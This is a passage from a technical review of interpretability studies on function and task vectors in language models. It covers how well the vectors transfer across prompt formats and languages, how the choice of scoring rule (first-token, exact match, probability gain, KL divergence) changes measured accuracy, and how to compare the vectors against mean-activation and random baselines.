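On all 12 tasks, the average over the six models was above the range Nadaf had predicted. Nadaf counts six of the predictions as wrong and the other six as partly confirmed.

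Plurals exceeded their predicted range by the most, averaging 96% when the predicted maximum was 50%. The vectors also worked on two tasks that depend on a word's characters, where Nadaf had expected little success. Capitalization averaged 47% when the prediction was at most 5%, and giving the first letter averaged 63% when the prediction was at most 20%. Capitalization worked in the Llama and Gemma models (41–87%) but not in Mistral (3–9%). Mistral got only 8% on capitalization with five examples, so it had little ability for the vector to trigger.

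The same explanation applies to the hypernym task, where the model has to name the category something belongs to. Accuracy with the vector was 8.5% in base Llama and 90.2% in base Gemma, a gap nearly as wide as the one on capitalization. With five examples, the two models got 9% and 92%. The vectors therefore reached 94% and 98% of few-shot accuracy, so almost all of the gap comes from the models or from how their answers are scored.

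In this study, the vector did better than five examples in 40 of the 72 combinations of task and model, so five examples are not a true ceiling. Nadaf reports each vector's accuracy at its best layer and strength, which probably helps explain both this result and the low predictions.

### Instructions in place of examples

Davidson and colleagues changed the prompts that vectors come from more drastically, replacing the examples with a written instruction so that the old and new prompts shared only the query. Llama 3.1 405B wrote instructions for each task, and the researchers used the five that worked best in the model they were testing. The resulting vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

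Two very different kinds of prompt can thus produce vectors for the same task, although the two kinds of vector come mostly from different attention heads.

To test whether the two vectors contain different information, Davidson and colleagues added both at once. This gave higher accuracy than either vector alone in three of their four main models. But adding two vectors also makes the intervention stronger, so as a control they added the same vector twice. In some cases, this worked about as well as adding both. The vectors may complement each other, but some of the benefit comes from the added strength alone.

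Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, using the heads selected with one kind of prompt and the activations from the other. All the mixtures did worse than ordinary vectors. Combining heads selected with instructions and activations from examples usually worked better than the reverse. They conclude that the heads used for instructions also play a minor part in learning from examples, while the heads used for examples are less useful for instructions.

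They support this with the heads' individual effects, but the conclusion depends on the measure. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the instruction heads raise the right answer's probability by 0.0037 in example prompts, while the example heads raise it by only 0.0019 in instruction prompts. But each group should also be compared with the heads selected for that kind of prompt, which raise the probability by 0.0147 in example prompts and 0.0067 in instruction prompts. By this relative measure, the instruction heads have 25% of the effect in example prompts, and the example heads have 28% in instruction prompts. The relative measure favors the example heads more clearly in the other three main models. The accuracy of the mixed vectors is therefore better evidence for the asymmetry than the individual effects are.

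### Multiple-choice questions and foreign-language examples

Opiełka and colleagues vary the form of the correct answer across seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tense and plurals. Each relation appears in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. For example, a multiple-choice question about antonyms gives the word "unveil" and four options, and the correct answer is the letter next to "conceal". They use 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in total, and test Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B.

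For every prompt, Opiełka and colleagues summed the outputs of the heads with the highest average indirect effects, then compared these vectors by cosine similarity. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of format had an average similarity of 0.90, although most pairs came from different tasks. Vectors for the same task had a similarity near 0 when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. The vectors still clustered by format when the multiple-choice prompts required the word itself instead of a letter, so the difference between answering with words and with letters doesn't fully explain the clustering.

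These similarities are striking, but they don't show that the vectors have no task information in common. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format part $f$ and a task part $c$ at right angles to each other, and that different tasks and different formats have unrelated parts. Then

$$\text{same format, different task: } \frac{|f|^2}{|f|^2+|c|^2} \qquad \text{same task, different format: } \frac{|c|^2}{|f|^2+|c|^2}$$

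The two add up to 1, so if the first is 0.90, the second is 0.10, even though the task part is exactly the same in both formats. We would therefore expect near-zero similarity if the format made up most of the vector. Opiełka and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that any shared task representation isn't linearly accessible, which doesn't follow from these numbers.

Vector similarity is also a poor predictor of behavior. In Nadaf's study, once the task was accounted for, the similarity of two templates' vectors explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variance in transfer.

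Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that represent the task in the same way across formats. They gave a head a high score if its outputs were similar for prompts with the same task and less similar for prompts with different tasks. They call the sum of the top heads' outputs a concept vector. In all four models, the top five heads for concept vectors and function vectors had no overlap, and the top 20 had at most four in common. Concept vectors clustered more by task than by format, though partly because the researchers selected the heads for that property.

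The researchers used ambiguous prompts to compare how the two kinds of vector steer a model. Each prompt contains three examples of one task, such as antonyms, and two of English-to-French translation. Without a vector, the model tends to translate the query. They tried to make it do the other task using vectors from each of the three formats. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability in Llama 3.1 70B when the query was "salty".

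| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open questions, French | "su" (+31), "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The tokens "su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", which both mean "sweet". So the function vector from French examples made the model give an opposite, but in French. A test that accepts only the English word would count this as a failure to transfer the task. The vector from multiple-choice examples did worse, because it mainly promoted the bracket that comes before the answer letter.

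The broader results were similar. Function vectors had larger effects when they came from English open questions, but often lost much of their effect when they came from another format, especially multiple choice. Concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects.

However, concept vectors had almost no effect in zero-shot prompts, so they don't provide a format-independent way to trigger tasks. The ambiguous prompts already contain three examples of the desired task, so a vector only has to make the model favor that task over translation. The researchers also multiplied both kinds of vector by 10 or 15, depending on the model. This strengthens any format information along with the task information, and may have made the bracket problem worse.

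Another experiment shows that activations from multiple-choice examples do contain usable task information. Opiełka and colleagues took average head outputs from prompts in one format and inserted them, one head at a time, while the model processed scrambled prompts in another format. The table gives the largest average indirect effect of any head in Llama 3.1 70B.

| Source of the activations | Scrambled prompt | Largest effect |
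|---|---|---|
| French open questions | English open questions | 0.41 |
| Multiple choice | English open questions | 0.23 |
| English open questions | French open questions | 0.22 |
| Multiple choice | French open questions | 0.12 |
| English open questions | Multiple choice | 0.02 |
| French open questions | Multiple choice | 0.01 |

Transferring a single head's output from multiple-choice examples to a scrambled prompt raised the probability of the right English word by 23 points. The scrambled prompt still shows that answers are single English words, which may keep the model from answering in the multiple-choice format. Transfer into multiple-choice prompts barely worked, but a single head's output might have little effect there wherever it came from.

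### Translation vectors and the target language

Function vectors from Spanish examples raised the probability of French translations almost as much as vectors from French examples did. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the vectors contain a general signal for translation or foreign languages. French was the only foreign language in their ambiguous prompts, so a general signal would be enough to favor it.

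In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) tested this idea directly. They extracted vectors from English-to-French, English-to-German and English-to-Spanish examples in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Tiny Aya). They then added each vector to zero-shot prompts for 120 English words and looked up the correct translations in ten languages.

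The measure was the rank of each translation's first token among all the tokens the model could produce next. The vectors improved the average rank in all ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, which didn't appear in the examples. The gains were largest for languages whose translations ranked lowest without the vectors.

Two further results support a shared mechanism. The tasks of translating English into French, German and Spanish shared eight of their top ten heads in Gemma, seven in Llama and six in Tiny Aya. Removing the vector's direction from the models' activations lowered the rank of translations across languages but changed accuracy on 11 general benchmarks by at most three points.

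However, a token's rank can improve without the model producing the correct translation. Laiyk and colleagues point out that a token that moves from rank 10,000 to rank 5,000 has improved greatly but is still far from the top. Their tests don't show how often a French vector makes the model produce a Japanese word, or even a French one.

A vector from French examples that promotes ten languages is also not clearly a success, because the examples specified French. If the vector conveys only "translate", it generalizes across languages because it has lost part of the task. This could be one reason why Todd and colleagues' French vector had low accuracy in some larger models, since words from several languages would compete to be the top prediction.

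The vector may be even less specific, promoting words with the same meaning in any language, including English. For "fridge", the tokens that gained the most probability in Gemma included "refrigerator" and "fridge" itself, alongside Spanish and French translations. Comparing the vector with a synonym vector would help separate translation from this broader effect.

### Why the studies disagree

Nadaf and Opiełka et al. both vary the format, but only Opiełka et al. change the form of the answer. For the input "hot", the correct answer is "cold" in all of Nadaf's antonym templates, while in Opiełka et al. it could be "cold", a French word or a letter in brackets. Both sets of results can be right, because a vector that combines the task with the form of its answers would transfer well in Nadaf's tests and badly in many of Opiełka et al.'s.

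This also fits the results Todd and colleagues got with natural sentences, where the expected answer was still a single English word. It doesn't explain why their vectors lost more accuracy in the 20 new templates than Nadaf's did, because the answers stayed the same in those templates too. The likely reason is that a bare query gives the model no other clue to the task. When the prompt says "antonym", a vector can lose some of its task information without much effect on accuracy.

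None of the studies ran a test that could separate these two explanations. Researchers could add vectors from multiple-choice examples to Nadaf's templates, which name the task and call for a word, and to bare queries. If the model produced the opening bracket in both cases, the form of the answer would be the main obstacle. If it gave the right word in the templates but not after bare queries, the vector would be failing to convey the task.

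## Counting a correct answer

Every test of a function vector needs a rule for which outputs count as correct. For example, a test of antonyms needs a rule for whether to accept the French word for "sweet" as the opposite of "salty". The rules in use lead to different scoring mistakes, so the same vector can look better or worse depending on the rule.

### Six rules and their errors

In zero-shot prompts, Todd and colleagues count an answer as correct if the model's top next token matches the answer's first token. In ordinary sentences, they look for the answer in the next five tokens, or the next ten for capital cities. Hendel and colleagues use only single-token answers. A stricter rule requires the whole output to match the reference answer. Researchers can also measure how much the vector raises the probability of the right answer, or how closely the model's output probabilities match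 those it produces when the prompt contains real examples.

| Rule | Wrong output it can accept | Right output it can reject |
|---|---|---|
| Top token matches the answer's first token | "Port Louis" when the answer is "Port Moresby" | A synonym, or "the" before the answer |
| Same rule, but only single-token answers | "colder" when the answer is "cold" | A synonym |
| Answer appears within five or ten tokens | "not cold" when the answer is "cold" | An answer that comes after a long lead-in |
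| Whole output matches exactly | A lucky guess, such as "positive" for every review | "Lima, Peru" when the answer is "Lima" |
| Probability of the answer rises | A rise from 0.1% to 4% that leaves another answer on top | An answer that was already likely and can't rise much |
| Probabilities match those with examples | A copy of the model's own mistakes | A better answer than the model gives with examples |

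First-token accuracy is usually at least as high as exact-match accuracy, because an output that matches the whole answer normally begins with the answer's first token. But a model can sometimes write the same word with different tokens. When Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J the query "Syria" and added the capital-city vector, both "Damascus" and "Dam" became more likely. If the model wrote "Dam" and then "ascus", it would give the right answer but fail the first-token test.

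The gap between the two rules depends on the task. For antonyms it should be small, because Todd and colleagues kept only single-token words. GPT-J's 48% accuracy with the antonym vector would change little under exact matching, if the evaluator ignored any text after the answer. The 83% for capital cities and the 45% for French could fall, because many of those answers take several tokens.

Using only single-token answers nearly closes this gap, but it ties the test to the tokenizer. A word that is one token in one model may be three in another, so the same rule can produce different test sets for different models. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) also uses single-token answers, and it needed a special fix even for digits because of how Mistral 7B handles them.

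Searching the generated text counts more answers as correct, and a longer search counts more still. With the capital-city vector, GPT-J continued a sentence about visiting Grenada with "I was in the capital, St. George's". A search of the first five tokens would have missed the name. But a longer search also counts answers that the vector didn't cause. Without a vector, GPT-J named the capital in 23% of its completions of "If you ever travel to x, you have to visit".

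A text search can also find the answer inside another word. With the antonym vector, GPT-J completed 'The word "limitless", means' with "finite". A search that doesn't require whole words would also count "infinite" as correct, although it means the same as "limitless". This can't have happened often in the antonym tests, since GPT-J scored below 3% on them without a vector.

Probability gain is more sensitive than accuracy, but its size is hard to interpret. Billa studies steering vectors, which push a model towards a concept and usually come from a difference between average activations. The best vector for continents raised the probability of the target word by 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B. A vector for gender raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa attributes this small gain to a starting probability of about 0.4, but that left room for a gain of up to 0.6, so the starting point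 can't be the whole explanation.

### Capitals that begin with "Port"

The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis, the capital of Papua New Guinea is Port Moresby, and the capital of Trinidad and Tobago is Port of Spain. If the tokenizer turns "Port" and the space before it into a single token, all three answers have the same first token.

Now suppose that a vector makes "Port" the top token for all three countries but does nothing to help with the rest of the name, and that the model always continues with "Louis":

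| Query | Expected answer | Output | First-token rule | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | Port Louis | Port Louis | Right | Right |
| Papua New Guinea | Port Moresby | Port Louis | Right | Wrong |
| Trinidad and Tobago | Port of Spain | Port Louis | Right | Wrong |

First-token accuracy is 100%, while exact-match accuracy is 33%. If the model wrote only "Port", exact-match accuracy would be zero and first-token accuracy would still be 100%.

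The model may be able to complete the name without the vector, though. "Papua New Guinea" is still in the prompt, so after writing "Port" the model might add "Moresby" based on what it learned in training. First-token accuracy would then be a good guide to accuracy on the full answer. We can only tell whether this happens by letting the model finish its answer.

This particular error is small on a full list of countries. Including Port Vila and Port-au-Prince, five capitals have names that begin with the word "Port". If all five are among the 197 pairs in the capitals dataset, crediting "Port" alone would add at most 2.5 percentage points to accuracy. The problem could be larger in tasks where the answer is a country, such as saying where a landmark is. If a model has only produced "United", its full answer could be the United States, the United Kingdom or the United Arab Emirates.

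### A French synonym that counts as wrong

First-token scoring can also make a vector look worse than it is. In an appendix, Todd and colleagues measure how much a vector changes the log probability of each token $w$:

$$\Delta(w) = \log f(p \mid h_\ell := h_\ell + v_t)[w] - \log f(p)[w]$$

The first term uses the probability of $w$ with the function vector added at layer $\ell$, and the second uses its probability without the vector. For the query "advertisement", the dataset expects "publicité". These tokens rose the most when they added the French vector in GPT-J:

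| Token | Change in log probability | French word it could begin |
|---|---|---|
| ann | +7.6 | annonce (advertisement) |
| aff | +6.8 | affiche (poster) |
| annon | +6.7 | annonce (advertisement) |
| ré | +6.2 | réclame (an older word for advertisement) |
| pub | +6.1 | publicité (advertisement) |

If these are natural logarithms, the vector made "ann" about 2,000 times as likely and "pub" about 460 times as likely. "Annonce" is a valid translation, but if "ann" or "annon" ranked first, the test would count the answer as wrong. Todd and colleagues don't report which token ranked first, so we know only that the rule could reject a good answer here. Even "pub" might get no credit, because some tokenizers could split "publicité" after "public".

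Valid answers also split the model's probability among themselves. Suppose the model gives 15% of its probability to "ann", 12% to "annon", 13% to "pub" and 20% to the English word "ad". If its next token were sampled from these probabilities, it would begin a correct French answer 40% of the time, but the test scores only the top token, which is "ad".

Todd and colleagues conclude that top-token accuracy misses some of a vector's effects. In one of their examples, GPT-J mistranslated "wolf" even with the vector. The token that rose most was "lou", the beginning of the correct answer, "loup", but "ours", French for "bear", rose almost as much (6.2 compared with 6.3). A large rise for the right answer's first token is therefore weak evidence that the model can distinguish that answer from related words.

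The simplest remedy is to accept several answers. A researcher could list the valid translations of each word and add the probabilities of the tokens that begin them. Billa suggests a similar sum for steering vectors but doesn't test it. The researcher would have to use the same list with and without the vector, because a longer list raises the score in either case.

### Comparing probabilities with those from real examples

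Another approach does without reference answers. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a vector should give the model the same output probabilities as real examples do. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

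$$d = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{c \in C} P_{\text{ex}}(c \mid x)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{ex}}(c \mid x)}{P_{\text{vec}}(c \mid x)}\right]$$

$C$ is the set of possible labels, $P_{\text{ex}}$ is the model's probability for a label with examples, and $P_{\text{vec}}$ is its probability with the vector. The measure is an average over queries $x$, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose that, with examples, the model assigns a 90% probability to a film review being positive. One vector leads it to assign 60% and another 95%. The top answer is the same with both vectors, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them. The divergence is 0.23 for the 60% vector and 0.02 for the 95% vector.

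To find out whether this measure predicts accuracy, Kwon and colleagues tested four kinds of vector, including function vectors and task vectors, on four classification datasets in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They repeated each test 20 times with different examples. Lower divergence went with higher accuracy, and most of the correlations were above 0.6 in magnitude.

We should partly expect this. With examples, the models got 85–98% of answers right on these four datasets, so a vector that closely copies them will usually be right too. On a harder dataset, where reviews have five possible ratings, Llama got only 48% right with examples, so a vector that copied it perfectly would be wrong more than half the time.

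The measure also covers only part of the model's output distribution. Kwon and colleagues look only at the possible labels, use the first token of any longer label, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. If a vector leaves "positive" with a probability of 0.09%, "negative" with 0.01%, and other words with the remaining 99.9%, rescaling gives the two labels 90% and 10%. The divergence from the example above is then zero, even though the model would almost never write either label.

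Their accuracy scores have the same restriction, because they take the most likely label from the list as the model's answer. These are the averages over eight classification datasets in Llama 3.1 8B, with accuracy on real examples as the ceiling:

| Method | Accuracy | Headroom recovered | Share of few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 63.5% | – | 77% |
| Function vector | 66.8% | 17% | 81% |
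| Task vector | 70.8% | 38% | 86% |
| Linear task vector | 75.5% | 62% | 91% |
| Up to 30 real examples | 82.7% | – | – |

Kwon and colleagues found that the function vector's gain was small in all five models they tested, between 0.8 and 3.3 points. One likely reason is that this rule gives a vector no credit for conveying what the labels are. The function vectors may also have been weaker than they could be, because Kwon and colleagues used only ten heads, while Todd and colleagues used more in models larger than GPT-J.

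Kwon and colleagues designed the linear task vector to reduce the divergence. They run 256 unlabeled queries with and without examples and record the model's final hidden state each time. They then fit a matrix $W$ that predicts the difference between the two states from the state without examples. For a new query, the vector is $v = W h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the final state without examples.

Kwon and colleagues say that their method improves average accuracy by 9.2%. That figure is the method's lead, in percentage points, over its best rival in Llama 2 13B. It is the largest of the method's five leads, which average 5.7 points and go as low as 2.9.

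The linear task vector is also different for every query, so its success doesn't show that one vector can represent a task. When Kwon and colleagues used the same vector for every query, accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B was 55.7%, below the 63.5% with no vector. But this is a harsh test of a fixed vector, because they added it at the end of the model. Todd and colleagues report that function vectors also have almost no effect when added in late layers, since they depend on later computation.

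In a variant of the method, accuracy depended on the model being copied. Kwon and colleagues fitted a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to the outputs of a 72-billion-parameter one, and the small model's average accuracy rose from 73.6% to 80.0%. But its accuracy fell by 13 points on a dataset of question types, where the large model did worse than the small one when both were given examples.

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments mainly cover short outputs, such as one-token labels and single numbers. For numbers, they measure squared error, which penalizes close answers less than distant ones. A first-token test would reject 3.98 when the answer is 4.02, although the two differ by only 0.04.

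### Answers of a sentence or more

The probability of a whole answer is a product with one factor for each token:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

First-token scoring checks only the first token of an answer. If a model got the first token right 90% of the time, and each later token right 95% of the time when all earlier tokens were right, it would get a full 20-token answer right only about 34% of the time ($0.90 \times 0.95^{19}$).

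The first token of a sentence often reveals little about the task. Many English sentences begin with "The", so a vector could score well by promoting that word. A good sentence can also begin in several ways, so a good output could be marked wrong. Two outputs that Tikhonov and colleagues got from Llama-3-8B with task vectors show both kinds of error, if we use the model's answer when prompted with examples as the reference.

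| Task | Output with examples | Output with task vector | First-token rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorize a banana, a pen and a shark | "Banana: Fruit, Pen: Writing Instrument…" | "Banana, Pen, Shark…" | Right |
| Translate a sentence about a novel | "Le roman explore les complexités…" | "Ce livre explore les complexités…" | Wrong |

The translation differs from the one with examples in only two of its 12 words, saying "this book" instead of "the novel". Exact matching would correctly reject the list, but it would also reject this translation.

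### Adding the vector once or at every step

A model writes a long answer one token at a time, so a researcher has to decide whether to add the vector only before the first token or again before every new one. This choice doesn't affect first-token accuracy, because the two procedures are identical until the model has written the first token, but it can greatly affect the rest of the answer.

If the researcher adds a function vector once in a middle layer, later tokens can still pick up its effects through attention. But the effects may fade, or the answer may need different information at different points, as in the car advertisements of Tikhonov and colleagues. Adding the vector at every step sustains its effect, sometimes for too long. With the Spanish vector repeated this way, GPT-J continued "When I think of shoes, I usually" with "pense sobre zapatos" and then began a new sentence,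 "When I pense sobre". A repeated capital-city vector might push the model to start naming another capital after "Port", when it should write "Louis".

Kwon and colleagues compared the two procedures in Llama 3.1 8B. They scored translations into French with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences match a reference translation, and summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words match a reference summary. They used accuracy for math problems.

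| Vector | Translation | Summaries | Math problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 22.9 | 22.3% |
| Before the first token only | 30.5 | 26.0 | 20.4% |
| At every step, fitted to all steps | 29.9 | 25.9 | 28.6% |
| At every step, fitted to the first step | 17.2 | 21.0 | 1.6% |
| Real examples instead | 35.7 | 36.1 | 49.7% |

A method fitted only to the start of an answer did great damage when applied to the whole answer. On math problems, adding a vector at every step helped only when the method had been fitted to every step. Function vectors also come from the point just before an answer begins, so adding one repeatedly could cause similar problems. But Todd and colleagues got good results from adding theirs repeatedly in ordinary sentences, where the expected answers were short.

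The second row of the table partly supports first-token scoring. The method in that row acts after all the layers have finished, so a vector added before the first token can affect the rest of the answer only by changing the first token. Changing that token alone recovered 29% of the headroom in translation and 24% in summaries, perhaps because a good first token stops the model from starting in the wrong language or format. It didn't help with math, where the answer depends on a chain of later steps.

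### What to report for each kind of answer

For one-word answers, top-token accuracy is a reasonable main score if the evaluator accepts all valid synonyms and checks that the word ends where it should. Reporting the probability of the right answer with and without the vector also helps, since it can reveal a vector that raises this probability, but not quite enough to make the answer the top token. In classification, evaluators should say whether the model could give any token or had to choose from the labels, because a model that never writes a label scores zero if any token is allowed but may do better than chance if it must choose a label.

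For names and phrases of several tokens, evaluators should report both first-token and full-answer accuracy on the same outputs. Todd and colleagues change the prompt and the scoring rule together, so their results don't show how much the rule itself matters. Dividing full-answer accuracy by first-token accuracy roughly shows how often the model finishes an answer it started correctly. In the "Port" example, this ratio would be 33%. Readers also need to know the tokenizer, how many answers begin with the same token, where the evaluator cuts off the output, and whether the evaluator adds the vector once or at every step.

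First-token accuracy is a poor main score for open-ended answers. It is better to grade the whole output, with separate scores for format and correctness, as Tikhonov and colleagues do, and to check a sample of the grades against human judgments. The grader shouldn't know which outputs came from the vector, and it should also grade the model's answers to prompts with no examples and to prompts with real ones. If the vector acts at every step, evaluators should let the model continue past the end of the answer, because a short cutoff would hide problems like the half-Spanish sentence about shoes.

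## Comparing the vector with mean activations and other simple vectors

A function vector that raises accuracy from 5% to 57% has an effect, but a simpler vector might have the same effect. Researchers can check by adding other vectors to the model's activations on the same prompts. Each comparison rules out a different explanation, though some rule out very little.

### Six rivals

Each vector being compared is added to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ in the same way, $h'_\ell = h_\ell + \lambda u$, where $u$ is the vector and $\lambda$ is its strength. The original function vector is $v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$, the sum of the selected heads' average outputs on task $t$.

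| Rival | $u$ | What it shows if the function vector does better |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | $0$ | Adding the vector helps |
| Random vector | $r$, with $\lVert r \rVert = \lVert v_t \rVert$ | The direction matters, not just the size of the disturbance |
| Random heads | $\sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal R} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$, with as many heads in $\mathcal R$ as in $\mathcal A$ | The choice of heads matters |
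| Another task's vector | $v_{t'}$ | The vector contains something specific to task $t$ |
| Layer average | $\bar h^{\,t}_\ell$ | The selected heads work better than the whole hidden state |
| Layer average minus a general mean | $\bar h^{\,t}_\ell - \mu_\ell$ | Selecting heads does more than remove shared content |

Even a comparison with no vector can change how many tasks count as successes. Nadaf treats a vector as working on a task if accuracy is above 10%. In base Llama 3.1 8B, nine of the 12 tasks pass, but six of those nine would also pass without a vector. The vectors do raise accuracy, by an average of 25 to 41 points depending on which of the six models is used, but the threshold doesn't measure that improvement.

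A random vector is a weak baseline. In GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions, its cosine similarity to any other direction is typically about 1/64, so it will almost never point towards a task. It can test whether any disturbance of the same size would work, but only if the sizes match. Nadaf's vectors have lengths of 277–283 in the Gemma models and 9.7–12.6 in the Mistral models, so a random vector of length 10 would be a reasonable test in Mistral but nearly meaningless in Gemma. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) notes that early work on activation steering included random directions and checks for effects on unrelated behavior. By contrast, Nadaf's baselines include only the unsteered model, with and without examples.

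Random heads are a better control because their outputs come from the same prompts. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella got 0–1% accuracy from sets of ten random heads, compared with 76–100% from the ten heads that Todd and colleagues selected in GPT-J. A random set of ten has about a 20% chance of including at least one of those heads, so evaluators should average over several sets. They should also scale the summed outputs to equal length, since random heads may have smaller outputs.

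A vector from another task is an even stricter comparison, because it can come from the same heads and prompt format and so share most of what isn't specific to the task. In one example from Todd and colleagues, GPT-J answers "Monday" with "Tuesday" both without a vector and with the next-item vector, so that answer isn't evidence that the vector has an effect. With the previous-item vector, the answer changes to "Sunday", which a general push to continue a sequence wouldn't explain.

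### What an average contains besides the task

The layer average is the mean hidden state over a task's example prompts:

$$\bar h^{\,t}_\ell = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} h_\ell(p)$$

Like the average outputs of single heads, the mean activation keeps whatever the prompts have in common. In Todd and colleagues' tests, every prompt has ten examples and ends with "A:", so the average also contains information about being at the end of a long list.

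It also contains features of the model's activations in general. Language models' activations don't spread evenly around zero but share a large offset in one direction, a property called anisotropy. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, split each activation into three parts:

$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + n_i$$

Here $f$ represents the target behavior, $b$ is the shared offset, and $n_i$ is whatever is particular to text $i$. If the $n_i$ cancel, the average over many texts approaches $\alpha f + b$, where $\alpha$ is the mean of the $\alpha_i$. Mean-centring estimates $b$ from the model's average activation on ordinary training text and subtracts it.

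They show the effect in GPT-2 XL by averaging activations over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then finding the tokens closest to each average. The top five were the same for all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centring, the fantasy vector was closest to words like "enchanted" and "magical", and the sports vector to words like "victorious" and "triumph".

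The offset can also weaken a vector. The state that receives the vector already contains $b$, so adding an uncentred average roughly doubles it. Before each layer reads the state, the model rescales it to a standard size, which means that a larger offset leaves less room for the task. Suppose the offset has length 10 and the task part has length 2, and ignore everything else. The size of the task part relative to the offset is then

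$$\text{raw average: } \frac{2\lambda}{10(1+\lambda)} \qquad \text{centred average: } \frac{2\lambda}{10}$$

At strength 1, the ratio is 0.10 for the raw average and 0.20 for the centred average. At strength 5, it is 0.17 for the raw average and 1.00 for the centred one. Increasing the strength of a raw average cannot raise the ratio above 0.20, because the offset grows along with the task component. A centred average has no such limit, although a very strong vector may disrupt the model in other ways.

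This may also help explain why the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues work well without centring. These vectors replace the old state instead of being added to it, so the offset appears only once.

### Which mean to subtract

Subtracting a reference mean removes only what the two averages share, so the choice of reference determines what is left.

| Reference mean | What subtraction mostly removes | What can remain |
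|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | The general offset | Prompt format, type of answer and mapping |
| Example prompts from many tasks | The offset, the position and the shared format | Whatever distinguishes this task from the average one |
| The same prompts without examples | The offset and anything the template already conveys | The effect of the examples, including their format |
| Shuffled-label prompts for the same task | The offset, the format and much of the answer type | Mainly the mapping |

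Jorgensen and colleagues use the first reference, and so does *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) when it applies mean-centring to function vectors. Their vectors can still convey the format of the examples. Nadaf uses the third:

$$u = \bar h_\ell(\text{with examples}) - \bar h_\ell(\text{without examples})$$

This is a difference of means, the usual recipe for steering vectors. Sometimes researchers have no matched set of texts to subtract. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common fallback, which is to subtract the mean of the whole dataset, including the texts that show the behavior. If a fraction $p$ of the texts show it, then

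$$m_+ - m_{\text{all}} = (1-p)(m_+ - m_-)$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the means of the texts with and without the behavior. The fallback gives the same direction but a shorter vector, half as long when $p$ is 0.5. A strength of 1 therefore doesn't mean the same thing for both vectors.

The reference $\mu$ cancels when a researcher subtracts one centred vector from another: $(m_2 - \mu) - (m_1 - \mu) = m_2 - m_1$. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) proves this equivalence for edits that change one value in a task to another. An ordinary function vector is added on its own, so the reference doesn't cancel.

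### Why the average was weak in 2023 and strong in 2026

Jorgensen and colleagues repeated the original zero-shot test of the layer average in GPT-J, using the same six tasks and scoring method. The table combines both papers' results, with headroom calculated from the 5.5% that Todd and colleagues got without a vector.

| Vector | Layer | Accuracy | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer average, original test | 9 | 9.5% | 4% |
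| Layer average, later test | 15 | 29.2% | 25% |
| Layer average minus mean of training text | 15 | 45.7% | 43% |
| Function vector, original test | 9 | 57.5% | 55% |

The function vector originally led the layer average by 48 points. Moving the layer average to layer 15 removes about 20 of these points, and centring it removes another 16 or 17. That leaves about 12 points that might come from selecting heads. This could be an underestimate, because layer 15 suits the centred average and the function vector might also do better at another layer.

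Most of the gain from centring came from the capital cities and French translation tasks, and the other four tasks improved slightly. Jorgensen and colleagues also found that centring didn't help at every layer, and that differences in anisotropy between layers didn't predict where it helped.

Nadaf's mean-difference vectors did much better. On antonyms, capital cities, past tense and plurals, they averaged 79% in base Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 37% without a vector and 86% with five examples. That is 85% of the headroom, so the high accuracy without a vector can't be the whole explanation. But the two studies differ in many other ways:

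| Choice | Layer average (2023) | Mean difference (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-J | Six newer models with 7–9 billion parameters |
| What the method subtracts | Nothing | The mean without examples |
| Layer | 9 | The best one found |
| Strength | 1 | The best one found, starting from values between 0.5 and 5 |
| Receiving prompt | A bare query, "Q: hot A:" | A template that names the task |
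| Scoring | The top token must match | On most tasks, the answer can appear anywhere in five new tokens |
| Queries | Only those the model gets right with ten examples | All |

The filter on queries favors the 2023 average if it has any effect. All the other differences probably favor the 2026 vectors.

To separate them, researchers could test four vectors in one model: the raw layer average, the average minus the mean of ordinary text, Nadaf's mean difference, and the original function vector. They would add each one to bare queries and to templates that name the task, both at a fixed layer with strength 1 and at the layer and strength that work best on a separate set of queries. All 16 conditions would use the same test queries and scoring. Researchers would need to vary these choices together because centring may matter much more at high strength, as the calculation above suggests.

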